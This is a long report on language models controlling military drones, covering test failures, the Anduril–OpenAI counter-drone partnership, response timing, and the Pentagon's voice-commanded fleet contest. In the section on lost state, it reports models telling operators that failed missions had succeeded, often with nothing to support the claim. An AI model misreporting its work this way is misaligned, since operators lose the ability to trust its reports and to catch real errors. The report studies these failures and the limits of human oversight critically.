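| Wrong object or place | The drone visits the other parking lot | An operator who can see the model's choice on a map |
| Valid but unintended task | The model waters a field that is wet enough | A separate program, if someone can write down the rule |
| Lost state | The model ends the mission with a drone still in the air | Software that reads the drone's actual condition |
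| Delay | The target moves before the next command | A faster controller close to the drone |

The irrigation mission is the clearest case of a valid but unintended task. The rule, which a programmer could write in one line, was to water the field if average humidity was below 57% or the temperature was above 30°C. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in nine runs out of ten but made the right decision in only four. GPT-5.2 tended to water when it shouldn't, and DeepSeek tended not to water when it should.

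Lost state is harder to notice because the model may report that everything went well. Ramos Silva and Burke recorded 124 failed trials, and in 62 of them the model reported to the operator that the mission had succeeded. In five of these, it was repeating a false message from the researchers' server. In 23 more, the server's message was true but easy to misread. Typically, the server returned "success" when it accepted a movement command, and the model treated this as confirmation that the drone had arrived. Nothing from the server supported the other 34 claims. One model declared its mission complete in a message that also gave the drone's position, 1,209 meters from the launch point.

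Delay affects even simple instructions. A model has no clock, so it can let time pass only by making another tool call, and the median turn took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model. This is why so few drones held their position for ten seconds. Delay is a bigger problem when the target moves. The outdoor targets that Park and colleagues simulated moved at only 0.3 meters per second, a fraction of walking pace. A truck driving at 50 kilometers an hour would cover almost 50 meters in the 3.5 seconds Gemini 3.7 Flash needed to choose one action.

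Hostile inputs can also make model-controlled robots misbehave.

A schema check catches a malformed order, such as one addressed to "drone tool", but it does not catch a wrong order in the correct format, because it cannot compare the order with what the operator meant. The two parking lots that the Army-funded drone confused were both real places on its map, and an order to fly to either one would have had the same form.

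Besides the format, that drone's software checked whether the drone could reach the destination and whether the path was free of obstacles. These checks help because they compare the order with the physical world, but an order to fly to the wrong parking lot would also pass them. *PEACE* (2026) describes a similar system for drones, in which software validates the whole mission plan before the flight and rejects actions outside fixed limits on altitude and area. If the target moves after the model has made the plan, the system detects this only when one of its tools fails.

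When a check rejects an order, the model can usually recover. In the routine missions that Ramos Silva and Burke tested, the server refused at least one command in 27 trials, and 22 of those still passed because the model corrected itself. Fixed limits also kept the drone inside the permitted area when a mission told the model to fly to a point 50 kilometers away, outside that area. The model declined in 48 of 110 trials, and the server blocked the command in the other 62. Such limits reduce the harm a wrong order can do, but if two trucks are both inside the permitted area, the drone may still go to the wrong one.

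### Twenty orders in a row

Small error rates add up over a mission. If a system interprets each order correctly 98% of the time, and one error makes another neither more nor less likely, its chance of interpreting all 20 orders in a mission correctly is 0.98^20, or about 67%. About one 20-order mission in three would include at least one misinterpreted order. To get through 20 orders without an error 95% of the time, the system would have to interpret each order correctly about 99.7% of the time.

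The voice system falls far short of that. At its 70.5% accuracy in clean audio, it would interpret both of two consecutive orders correctly about half the time.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A system may understand some voices much better than others. If it gets every order right for half of the operators and 96% right for the other half, the average is still 98%, and the average chance of 20 correct orders rises to 72%. But for the operators it understands less well, the chance is only 44%. Errors can also cause further errors, for example when a model wrongly treats a drone as landed and bases its next five orders on that mistake.

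Having the operator confirm each interpretation can improve these odds. If the operator catches nine out of ten wrong interpretations and repeats those orders until the system gets them right, the share of wrong orders falls from 2% to 0.2%. The chance of completing 20 orders without executing a wrong one then rises from 67% to 96%. If the operator catches only half, that chance rises to 82%.

It is hard to tell from the published tests which figure is realistic. Ameri and colleagues used synthetic voices and no human operators. Feng and colleagues had users approve each line of code before a simulated drone ran it, but did not report how often this prevented a mistake. The survey *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026) recommends that future benchmarks measure the burden of approval on people. This burden matters because an operator checking a system that is right 98% of the time sees 49 correct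 orders for each wrong one, and may stop looking closely after approving so many correct ones.

Confirmation also helps only with errors that the operator can see in advance. Someone looking at a map would probably notice the wrong parking lot, but could approve a ten-second hold without knowing that the drone will land after three seconds, or approve the pursuit of a truck that the model is too slow to follow. Those errors appear after the approval, so a person or software has to monitor the flight to catch them.

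### What simulation leaves out

Jamming is the largest difference between these tests and a battlefield. Ramos Silva and Burke disconnected a controlling program, a script with no language model, for four minutes during a simulated survey. The flight continued because the server already held the whole plan, and the link came back undamaged. An enemy can interrupt a link repeatedly or block it for the whole mission. An enemy can also interfere with satellite navigation so that the drone's reported position is wrong, and the model may then write a sensible order based on false information.

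Outdoor tests have run into problems even without an enemy. Ravichandran and colleagues placed relay radios around their test sites to keep the robots connected to GPT-4o, but lost communications and errors in the robots' estimates of their own movement still contributed to failures. A model aboard the drone doesn't need that connection, though in a test of 11 planning problems, a small onboard model solved 73% and GPT-4o solved all of them. Park and colleagues simulated four drones but could fly only two real ones, because the Wi-Fi signals of a third and fourth interfered with the others.

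Adding background noise to a recording is also a poor way to simulate speech in a noisy place. The voice test added interference to finished speech, so the synthetic speakers never raised their voices over an engine or repeated themselves because they couldn't hear the reply. It simulated an overloaded operator by dropping the drone's name at random. A frightened or exhausted person may also name the wrong drone, change an order halfway through or approve whatever appears on the screen. A simulation without people cannot measure how often these errors happen.

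## What did Anduril and OpenAI agree to do, and what can a language model add to counter-drone defense?

Stopping a hostile drone involves an enemy, a deadline of seconds and a weapon, none of which the published tests included. On December 4, 2024, Anduril and OpenAI announced that they would explore how OpenAI's models could help. Two years later, neither company has publicly reported a counter-drone system in service that uses one of those models. The US military has since chosen Lattice, Anduril's C2 software, as its common software for counter-drone defense, but public accounts of that separate decision describe sensor fusion and fire control, not language models.

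### What the companies announced

Anduril's announcement, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*, describes a "strategic partnership" to improve defenses against drones. The companies agreed only to explore how AI models could quickly combine urgent data, reduce operators' workload and improve their understanding of the situation, without committing to a product. They did not disclose the financial terms. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* suggested a link between the partnership and the $100 million Lattice Mesh contract that Anduril had won the day before.

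In all of these jobs, the model would only describe the situation to a person. An Anduril spokesperson similarly told Defense One that the tools would help "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately". But the partnership also aimed more broadly to improve how counter-drone systems "detect, assess and respond to" threats in real time, and responding to a drone can mean shooting it down. This wording doesn't rule out a model that recommends a weapon or sends it an order.

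The companies planned to train the models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and operations, but did not say what kind of training they meant. It might only teach an existing chatbot the vocabulary of air defense, or it might produce a model that can interpret sensor tracks directly. A general chatbot has learned from a vast amount of text but presumably from very few radar tracks, so it would need data like Anduril's to do much more than summarize the output of other software.

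Two days later, Anduril and the data company Palantir announced that they would compile data from Lattice, some of it classified, to train AI models. *We saw a demo of the new AI system powering Anduril's vision* (2024), in MIT Technology Review, says this larger collection should also help the work with OpenAI. Drone attacks are common enough to leave many records, but an aircraft full of people rarely looks like a threat on radar, so a model would have few examples to help it avoid its worst possible error, mistaking such an aircraft for a threat.

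OpenAI said the work would only enhance systems that Anduril sells the Pentagon to defend US soldiers from drone attacks, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI*. The newsletter AI News also reported that OpenAI's technology would not be used in Anduril's other weapons. Anduril's own announcement is worded more loosely, saying that the partnership "will focus on" counter-drone systems, which does not rule out other uses. The threats it lists include "legacy manned platforms", meaning existing kinds of crewed aircraft.

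### How OpenAI's rules changed

A year earlier, OpenAI's usage policies would probably have prohibited the project. Until January 10, 2024, they banned activities with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI had dropped the second example when it rewrote the policies. The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others and listed developing or using weapons as an example.

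OpenAI's spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that a broad principle such as "Don't harm others" is easy to grasp and applies in many contexts. He added that the company wanted to do some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Those tools were meant to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. A spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed such projects. That is a fair complaint about a flat ban, but OpenAI could have solved the problem by adding an exception for cybersecurity instead of removing the whole phrase.

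Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security company Trail of Bits, objected that the new policy put legality ahead of safety. Developing weapons and fighting wars are often lawful, she argued, but a language model's errors and biases can kill civilians even in a lawful war. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, said that replacing "military and warfare" with "weapons" might let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not help to develop weapons in a narrow sense. She thought the distinction disingenuous, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control. Eleven months later, OpenAI announced its partnership with Anduril, which makes command-and-control software.

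OpenAI defended the deal in similar terms. A spokesperson said the partnership "does not involve leveraging our technology to develop systems designed to harm others", as quoted in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Strikes Deal With Military Contractor to Provide AI for Attack Drones*. Al-Sibai called this a glaring loophole.

The defense depends on reading "others" to mean only people, so that a system that destroys drones does not harm others. It fits less well with Felix's explanation in January that OpenAI disallowed any use of its technology, including by the military, to develop or use weapons or to destroy property. An interceptor that rams a drone is a weapon, and the drone is property. OpenAI could reply that a model that only informs the operator doesn't use a weapon. That reply is plausible for a model that summarizes tracks but much weaker for one that picks the interceptor. The companies have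 not published which they had in mind.

Some OpenAI employees raised the same problem within hours of the announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* reports that they asked on an internal forum how the company would keep the technology from being used against crewed aircraft or for other military purposes. One accused the company of playing down what it means to work with a weapons manufacturer. Executives answered that the work was purely defensive, that democratically elected governments need advanced technology, and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Some employees pointed out that the United States also arms authoritarian allies.

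The executives' case for helping democracies is an argument for military work in general, and it doesn't answer the employees' practical question of what would stop a model built for drone defense from being used for something else.

The partnership also had supporters inside and outside the company. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), discussed it in a Washington Post op-ed, which CSET lists as *Partnership with AI companies is just what the military needs* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* noted that Anthropic had joined with Palantir a month before the OpenAI-Anduril partnership to offer its Claude models to US intelligence and defense agencies.

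### What has become of the partnership

No deployment of an OpenAI model in Anduril's counter-drone systems had become public by early December 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) sent Amnesty International a two-page letter answering questions about its military work. The letter covers the company's general policies and the limits in its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, including a ban on directing autonomous weapons, but does not mention Anduril. Public information does not show whether the companies dropped the project, absorbed it into other work or continued it in secret.

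Under a rule in the letter, OpenAI's customers may not automate high-stakes decisions in fields such as national security "without appropriate human review". Shooting at an aircraft is surely a high-stakes decision. If a product did appear and the rule applied to Anduril, an OpenAI model could not make that decision alone, but the rule does not specify what counts as appropriate review when a person has ten seconds.

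### What Lattice does in US counter-drone defense

Lattice has advanced quickly. In October 2025, Anduril won a US Army competition for counter-drone fire control, the part of a weapon system that works out where to aim and when to fire (Ames, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*, 2025). In November, Anduril identified the program as IBCS-M, the version of the Army's Integrated Battle Command System for units on the move. The company did not disclose the deal's value or length, according to Munoz's *US Army, Anduril reach deal on IBCS Maneuver programme*.

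Anduril says the software will combine sensor data, automate fire control and let one operator manage several threats at once. DefenseScoop (2025), citing Anduril's press release, reported that during a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, the company connected a sensor and an effector within hours, without having known about them beforehand. The system then reportedly shot down all four targets. Connecting unfamiliar equipment that fast is probably the more useful result. Four shots are too few to establish a hit rate, since a system that hits two times in three would still hit all four targets about one time in five.

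"Automate fire control" can mean that software calculates the aim and a person chooses when to fire, or that software does both. Neither requires a language model.

In March 2026, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, made Lattice its common C2 software. The $87 million order was the first under a new umbrella agreement between the Army and Anduril, according to the company's statement in COTS Journal's *JIATF-401 Selects Lattice as Enterprise Tactical Command and Control Platform for C-UAS*. The agreement is nominally worth $20 billion, but that figure covers orders agencies can place, not money they have committed. The agreement also includes existing orders, as Fortune (2026) explained.

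The task force wanted a common system because incompatible equipment had slowed the response to drones. Its director, Matt Ross, said that tests and a visit to Ukraine had convinced him of the need (Scher, 2026, *Joint Interagency Task Force spearheads contract, unifies drone defenses*). Without such a system, one soldier might turn a camera by hand to find a drone, then type its location into a basic messaging program for a second soldier, who operates the weapon. Software that passes the track directly to the weapon removes the typing step, while a language model that helped the first soldier type faster would only shorten it.

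Falcon Peak 26.2, a US Northern Command exercise at Yuma in September 2026, put this arrangement into practice. At least 20 vendors took part, and each had to feed its sensor and targeting data into Lattice, as Vincent reported in *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (2026). The vendors tested interceptor drones, shotgun-based weapons and sensors in desert conditions like those along the US-Mexico border, where cartels use drones to smuggle drugs and watch troops. Becky Farmer, a spokesperson for the command, told reporters that the technology had to distinguish hostile drones from hobbyists' drones so that the military could respond within US law.

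A common system makes a language model easier to add later. Like any other software, a model connected to Lattice would have access to every sensor and weapon that Lattice already reaches, subject to the permissions the integrator sets.

### One engagement, stage by stage

The MIT Technology Review reporter watched Anduril demonstrate a drone defense in November 2024. A camera tower spotted a truck driving toward a base, and Lattice gave the operator the option to send a surveillance drone. He clicked, and the drone flew to the truck by itself. The tower lost sight of the truck behind some hills, but the drone's camera kept it on the map. Then someone got out of the truck and launched a drone. Lattice labeled it a threat and gave the operator the option to send an attack drone, which then locked onto the target. One more click would have made the attack drone ram the target, but the company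 stopped there because it is not allowed to bring down drones at that site.

In that account, the operator answered prompts with a mouse, and nobody spoke or typed a sentence. A language model would have to improve on answering prompts with a mouse.

A language model adds little to detection, the first step in counter-drone defense, because it is too slow to search raw sensor readings and can't find a drone that the sensors have missed. Better sensors help far more. "You can't fight what you can't see," Farmer told Vincent, adding that by the time the naked eye finds a drone, it may be too late to act.

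Tracking is mostly arithmetic. Software predicts where a drone should be next, compares the prediction with the new sensor reading and corrects its estimate. It does this faster and more accurately than a language model could, and can also calculate which of several drones will arrive first.

A language model could contribute most at the next stage, identification. Sensors can measure an object's size, speed and path, but the only record of its purpose may be in ordinary text. Suppose a drone approaches the east fence of a base. According to an email from the day before, a contractor will survey the roof of the east hangar, and according to a handwritten log, the survey has been moved to 2 p.m. Fusion software can't use either record unless someone has entered it in the right format. A language model can read both and tell the operator that a survey drone has permission to fly here, but not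 until 2 p.m.

The same model could also be confidently wrong. It might match the message to the wrong drone, or treat a contractor's permit as proof that the detected drone belongs to the contractor. An attacker who knew about the survey could fly the same type of drone at the same time. The operator should therefore see the original message next to the summary, and the model should add information to the track without changing its label.

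A small classifier is better suited than a language model to recognizing a drone in a camera image. A language model that can read images might still help with odd cases, such as a drone with something unusual hanging from it.

When the operator next decides how to respond, a language model could remind them of a relevant rule, such as a ban on firing the gun toward the highway, or list the available weapons in order of preference. Ordinary software can do both, with the same answer every time, if someone has put the rules and preferences into a form it can use. A model is more flexible when the rules exist only as a twenty-page document, but the operator has no time at that point to check whether it interpreted them correctly.

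A button is better than speech for ordering an interceptor to launch. Saying "send the interceptor at the northern drone" takes longer than clicking a marked target, and a speech system can mishear it, as Ameri and colleagues' tests showed. Voice might still suit a soldier whose hands are busy, provided the screen or headset repeats the order before anything launches. Once the interceptor is in the air, its own guidance steers it.

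Finally, someone has to check whether the drone is down. During an attack, that means looking at the radar track and the video at once. A language model would help more afterward, when it could draft the incident report or search old logs for similar flights.

A language model could therefore do much of its useful work between attacks, such as briefing the next shift, checking the list of permitted flights for contradictions or helping engineers write the code that connects a new sensor to Lattice. Errors in this work can still cause harm, but people have time to find them.

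### Forty-eight seconds

The time an operator has to respond depends on how far away the drone is when the system first tracks it. A drone flying at 150 kilometers an hour covers 41.7 meters a second, so one first tracked 2 kilometers away arrives in 2,000 / 41.7, or 48 seconds.

The table shows how that time is divided. The delays are assumptions, not measurements of Lattice or any other system, though 3 seconds is close to what large models needed for one response in published drone tests. The interceptor starts at the base and flies straight at the drone at twice its speed.

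| | No language model | One model call | Five calls in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software confirms and classifies the track | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Language model responds | 0 s | 3 s | 15 s |
| Operator decides | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Interceptor gets off the ground | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Time left at launch | 28 s | 25 s | 13 s |
| Distance from the base at interception | 780 m | 690 m | 360 m |
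| Time left if the interceptor misses | 19 s | 17 s | 9 s |

Without a language model, the drone is about 1,170 meters away when the interceptor launches. The interceptor covers two thirds of that distance while the drone covers one third, so they meet about 780 meters from the base. One call to a model brings the meeting point about 80 meters closer to the base, which the defenders could probably accept. Five calls in a row, which is not many for a model that works through tools, reduce the 780 meters by more than half.

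They can also leave no time for a second shot. Suppose the software needs 5 seconds to notice a miss and another interceptor needs 5 seconds to launch. The defenders can then try again in the first two cases but not in the third, and only if the operator's first approval covers both interceptors. If the operator needs another 10 seconds to approve the second one, there is no time for it in any of the three cases. An approval to "stop this drone" is therefore more useful to the defenders than an approval to "launch one interceptor", and it also gives the software more freedom.

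A model could save more time than it takes. If a summary takes 3 seconds to produce but lets the operator decide in 5 seconds instead of 10, the defense gains 2 seconds, though it loses 1 if the summary saves the operator only 2. It is better for the model to work while the operator is already looking at the video, so that nobody waits for it. A late summary then causes no delay unless the operator stops to read it.

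Earlier detection changes the result more than any of this. The Congressional Budget Office's rough radar range of a little over 6 miles would give the defenders almost four minutes against the same drone, enough time to call the model several times and check its answer carefully. But hills block radar, and a drone launched from a truck nearby may never be 6 miles away. A heat-sensing camera, with a range of 1.3 miles, gives about 50 seconds. A faster drone, flying at 300 kilometers an hour, would cover the 2 kilometers in 24 seconds, and delays unrelated to the language model already take up 20 of those.

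Defending against several drones at once is harder still. If the operator needs 10 seconds for each, interceptors can launch in time against the first three, but the fourth would launch two seconds after its target had arrived. The defenders could add operators or let one person approve a whole group. They could also let the software engage unless someone stops it, which moves the person from in the loop to on the loop. Free Press, in an opinion piece critical of Anduril, argues that Lattice removes the time for human judgment between detection and lethal action. Most of the time pressure comes from the speed and number of the drones and would exist without AI. The designers choose whether the software helps a person decide faster or makes the decision automatically.

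A language model might make group approval easier. An operator could say "engage the five from the north, but not the one with a transponder" instead of making many clicks on a crowded screen. But if the model puts the wrong aircraft in the group, a single approval authorizes engaging it along with the others.

### Is shooting down drones purely defensive?

There are serious reasons to treat drone defense differently from other military work. The target has no one aboard, and the defenders are responding to something flying at them that may kill people if they do nothing. Better identification could also protect bystanders, by sparing a harmless aircraft or by stopping an attack before debris falls on a crowded place. An engineer who refuses to help build a bomber could consistently agree to work on drone defense.

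But in Anduril's demonstration, Lattice also tracked a truck with at least one person in it, starting well before any hostile drone appeared. The operator would have had the truck's position on the map throughout. The system would need no new tracking to send an armed drone there, and that drone would be attacking people. Destroying the launch crew is an obvious military response, since a crew that survives can launch again.

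An older Anduril guide lists "Strike" among Lattice's task types, so Lattice can in principle carry such orders. Two days after the OpenAI announcement, Anduril and Palantir said that the military would be able to use Lattice together with Maven, a system that lets users choose targets with the help of computer vision. The limit to defense therefore has to come from contracts, permissions and the choice of what the model can reach, because the surrounding software does not impose it. None of this shows that an OpenAI model has taken part in an attack or that anyone planned for one to do so.

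Some of those restrictions could work well. For example, an integrator could give the model only the tracks of small airborne objects near one base and no way to create tasks. Restricting what a model has learned is harder. A model trained to judge from an object's movements whether it is a threat might, after some further training, do the same for vehicles, and that skill would be useful in choosing targets.

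A weapon used only against aircraft can still kill people if the software or the crew misidentifies an aircraft. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. A small drone is much easier to tell from an airliner, but a drone flying at 150 kilometers an hour is moving at an ordinary speed for a helicopter or light plane. A camera with a clear view can usually identify the aircraft. At night, in haze or behind a hill, the defenders may have only a radar track and less than a minute to decide.

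False alarms are a bigger problem where harmless flights are common, as they are over most of the United States. Suppose 1,000 drones fly near a base in a year and 10 of them are hostile. Software that flags 95% of the hostile drones and 2% of the harmless ones would flag about 10 hostile drones and 20 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the alarms would be false, even though the software would classify about 98% of all drones correctly.

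A language model that checked each alarm against permits and messages could considerably reduce false alarms. If it correctly cleared 15 of the 20 harmless drones, only one in three of the remaining alarms would be false. But if it also cleared one of the hostile drones because of a permit meant for someone else, the operator would have a written reason not to shoot at it.

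## What has the Pentagon's contest for voice-commanded drone fleets asked for, and who takes part?

The Pentagon wants one person to be able to command a fleet of uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles in ordinary words. In January 2026, it launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, which offers up to $100 million in prizes for software that makes this possible. According to press reports, the companies that won places include SpaceX, xAI and Palantir, and OpenAI supports two of the successful bids. Google won a place but withdrew, and Anthropic applied without success. The contest was meant to take about six months but was still unfinished in late November.

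### One order for a mixed fleet

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's outpost in Silicon Valley, launched the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), part of US Special Operations Command. DAWG continues some of the work of Replicator, an earlier program to buy thousands of small drones quickly. Replicator missed a delivery goal in August 2025. The drones also need operators. Ukrainian units fly theirs one at a time, but US commanders can't spare the troops for that, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*.

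In its launch announcement, DIU (2026) asked for a "layer of technology" that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into action by machines. The software has to choose the vehicles, write a task for each one, track their progress and change the plan when something goes wrong. It must also be "vehicle-agnostic", meaning it works with vehicles from different makers. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs DAWG, wants people to command by stating their goals and limits, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

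Earlier swarms did much less. The Navy's SWARM trials used about a dozen boats in very simple maneuvers, and the drones in its LOCUST trials flew choreographed maneuvers. Drone light shows are also misleading examples of swarming, as DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* explains, because they typically rely on preset routes and central control. Drones in a military swarm have to share information and keep operating when some are lost.

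Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) includes sample orders from the guidance for companies, such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a formation in which each craft travels behind and to the left of the one in front. A language model can pick out the formation and the five craft, and ordinary software can calculate their positions once someone has set the spacing. If the order is spoken, the craft numbers are the part most likely to go wrong, because numbers caused many of the errors in Ameri and colleagues' voice tests. But a mistake would soon be visible on the map.

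Another sample order is much harder to translate. It tells the vehicles to "hold position, conserve battery, and wait for further tasking" until a threat crosses a boundary called Line Bravo. The software needs the line's location and a definition of a threat, and a sensor must be able to detect the crossing. The order also doesn't say what the vehicles should do next. They might report the threat, retreat, follow it or attack it. A carefully designed system would ask the commander before the mission began, because choosing among these responses is a tactical decision, even if the system's designers call it translation.

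An enemy can jam the radio link, so asking later may be impossible. The guidance requires the orchestrator to work with intermittent connections and says it may eventually have to run without cloud access. The orchestrator must also give operators a realistic picture of when they can communicate with the vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control". A boat traveling at 30 knots covers a nautical mile in two minutes. If the link fails for that long and the map still shows the boat's last reported position as current, the operator may think there is time to stop it when it has already arrived.

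Without the cloud, the orchestrator would probably need a smaller open-weight model that runs on a computer in the field.

### Sprints, phases and targets

Companies had 12 days to apply, until January 25. Those selected had to be able to start testing within ten days of being notified. That was too little time to build an orchestrator from scratch, so the schedule favored companies that already had something close to a working product. DIU divided the contest into "sprints", short rounds of increasing difficulty. Companies could enter only before the first sprint, and any company that fails a sprint drops out. Emil Michael, then DIU's acting director, promised that companies that performed well would move immediately into follow-on contracts.

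Details of the number and content of the sprints come from press reports, not DIU's announcement. Manson's February Bloomberg report, *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*, described five phases over six months, starting with software alone and moving on to real vehicles. It also quoted a Pentagon description in which later stages involve "target-related awareness and sharing" and ultimately "launch to termination".

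The first phrase presumably means that the vehicles find possible targets and pass the information to each other and to the operator. The second could mean a vehicle's whole journey, from launch until its mission ends, or an attack that ends with the target's destruction. These are the same for a drone that explodes on impact.

Official statements also suggest, in more general terms, that the drones may be used as weapons. Michael Dodd, DIU's acting deputy director, said the software would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness of these systems", which Bloomberg took as a sign that the military would use the drones offensively. Donovan spoke of integrating "effects", a term that can include attacks, at a faster tempo.

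It is unclear from these statements who would approve an attack. Donovan called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said this person must always understand what the system is doing and why. But an operator can understand an attack without having approved it, and the announcement does not mention a required approval step.

Several people familiar with the contest told Manson that the Pentagon should use generative AI only to translate orders, not to control the drones' behavior. They worried about a model turning speech into operational decisions with no human in the loop. The order about Line Bravo shows that this limit may be hard to keep, because even a faithful translation of an incomplete order leaves out the same details.

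A separate Pentagon experiment raises a similar question about who chooses the target. On January 8, in the first trial of an effort called Swarm Forge, one drone led three expendable attack drones against three simulated tanks. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both accounts can be true if the operator chose the tanks and the leader drone then located them, but they give very different impressions of how much the operator decided.

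### Who entered, and on what terms

The Pentagon has not named any entrants in its announcements. Almost everything public about the entrants comes from Bloomberg, which relied on documents and anonymous sources.

| Company | Reported role | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Translating a commander's instructions, within other companies' bids | Two of these bids won places |
| SpaceX and xAI | The whole project | Won a place |
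| Palantir | Not public | Won a place |
| Google | Not public | Won a place, then withdrew |
| Anthropic | Translating a commander's intent and coordinating the fleet | Did not win a place |

OpenAI's role became public on February 13 in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said that its technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or hold authority over targeting. One of the two bids came from Applied Intuition, a defense contractor that works on autonomous vehicles. Manson reported that OpenAI's contribution to that bid covers only the "mission control" element, which converts voice and other instructions into a form that machines can use.

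An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that two existing partners had included the company's "open-source technology" in their bids. If this means an open-weight model, the partners can run it on their own computers, even without an internet connection. That would suit the Pentagon if it needs to work without the cloud, but OpenAI could not see which orders the model translates. The spokesperson said the company would ensure that any use of its tools followed its policies, but with a downloaded model, it would have to rely largely on its partners to keep to the plan.

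The plan also doesn't settle whether a translator counts as part of a weapon when the order is to attack. If a commander orders a strike and the model names the wrong vehicle, the error affects which target is struck, even though the model has no authority to choose one.

**SpaceX and xAI**, which had announced their merger early in February, were expected to work together on the entire project, including the later phases that deal with targets if they stay in the contest that long. Elon Musk, who leads both, signed an open letter in 2015 warning about autonomous weapons, and has argued for a ban on offensive ones that choose their own targets beyond meaningful human control. Entering the contest would not contradict that position if a person chooses every target, but the public descriptions of the later phases don't establish that a person will.

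Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported on February 19 that xAI was the only leading AI developer to bid, apart from OpenAI, which had a limited role. Bloomberg later found that Anthropic and Google had also submitted proposals.

**Anthropic** applied while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military uses of its model Claude. ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), which reproduces Bloomberg's report, describes a broader role than OpenAI's. Claude would have translated the commander's intent and coordinated the fleet, which means deciding at least some of what each drone does. The proposal did not use AI for autonomous targeting or weapons decisions, according to a person familiar with it. Anthropic also wanted a joint research program with the Pentagon on how to develop and evaluate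 autonomous weapons safely.

Anthropic opposes the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons but, according to the same person, did not think this project crossed that line. The contest could eventually produce lethal swarms, but a human "on the loop" would still be able to monitor the system and stop it if necessary. The Pentagon expects in its guidance that the radio link will fail at times, so the argument depends on whether the drones stop and wait or carry on with an attack when they lose contact.

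Bloomberg could not find out why the organizers turned Anthropic down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with the company can't be the reason, because he issued it on February 27, after the organizers had chosen the entrants. The dispute behind the order had started earlier and may have influenced the decision, but the quality of Anthropic's proposal may have too.

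Google told the government on February 11 that it was withdrawing from the contest, a few weeks after submitting its proposal. Its official reason was a lack of "resourcing", and it had held an internal ethics review before the decision, according to records that Bloomberg reviewed. Several employees who had worked on the bid were disappointed, according to the Bloomberg report, which UAS Vision reproduces in *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*.

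A Google spokesperson gave a slightly different explanation, saying that after reviewing the project, "we decided not to pursue a bid" to focus on work where the company's models are most effective. The statement is odd because Google had already submitted a successful bid. The spokesperson did not answer questions about the ethics review. The review may well have led to the withdrawal, but its findings are not public, and Google could also have decided that the project was not worth its engineers' time.

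Google continued to do military work. In April, more than 600 employees urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse a deal for classified work, Tom's Hardware reported, but the company signed it. The spokesperson told Bloomberg that giving the Pentagon access to existing models does not go as far as building special ones for it. On that view, the drone contest would have been a larger step than the classified deal, because it involved developing something new for military use.

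### Progress without results

On November 19, the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the program. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the results will be made public when the challenge ends. The announcement does not name a winner or the contest's current phase. It also gives no test results, so there is no public evidence of how many vehicles one person commanded, how often the software misinterpreted an order, or whether any trial involved a weapon.

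The contest has run past its planned six months, which would have ended in mid-July counting from the January launch, or in August counting from the first sprint. The Pentagon has not explained the delay. The software might not be good enough yet, or the organizers might have added more tests or been unable to get enough vehicles and test ranges.

No follow-on contract appears to have been made public by early December, despite the promise of immediate ones. But the effort may have moved closer to the people who buy equipment for troops. The official quoted in the November announcement, Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, works for the Pentagon's program manager for unmanned systems. He said the program would reduce operators' workload and turn standalone vehicles into a coordinated force.

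### Buying the interface separately

The orchestrator contest accepts only software. NextGenDefense reported that the software must work with existing military vehicles after minimal modification. The Pentagon buys the drones through other programs, including its Drone Dominance Program. In September, it announced the winners of that program's second round and planned to buy about 60,000 drones from them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*).

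A separate layer's main advantage is that engineers have fewer connections to build. Suppose the military has 20 kinds of vehicle and wants to try five orchestrators. If each pair needs its own connection, engineers have to build 100 (5 × 20). If they all use the same format for tasks, each needs only one adapter, for a total of 25 (5 + 20). The military can then replace a disappointing orchestrator without replacing the vehicles, and a new drone maker doesn't have to build its own voice interface.

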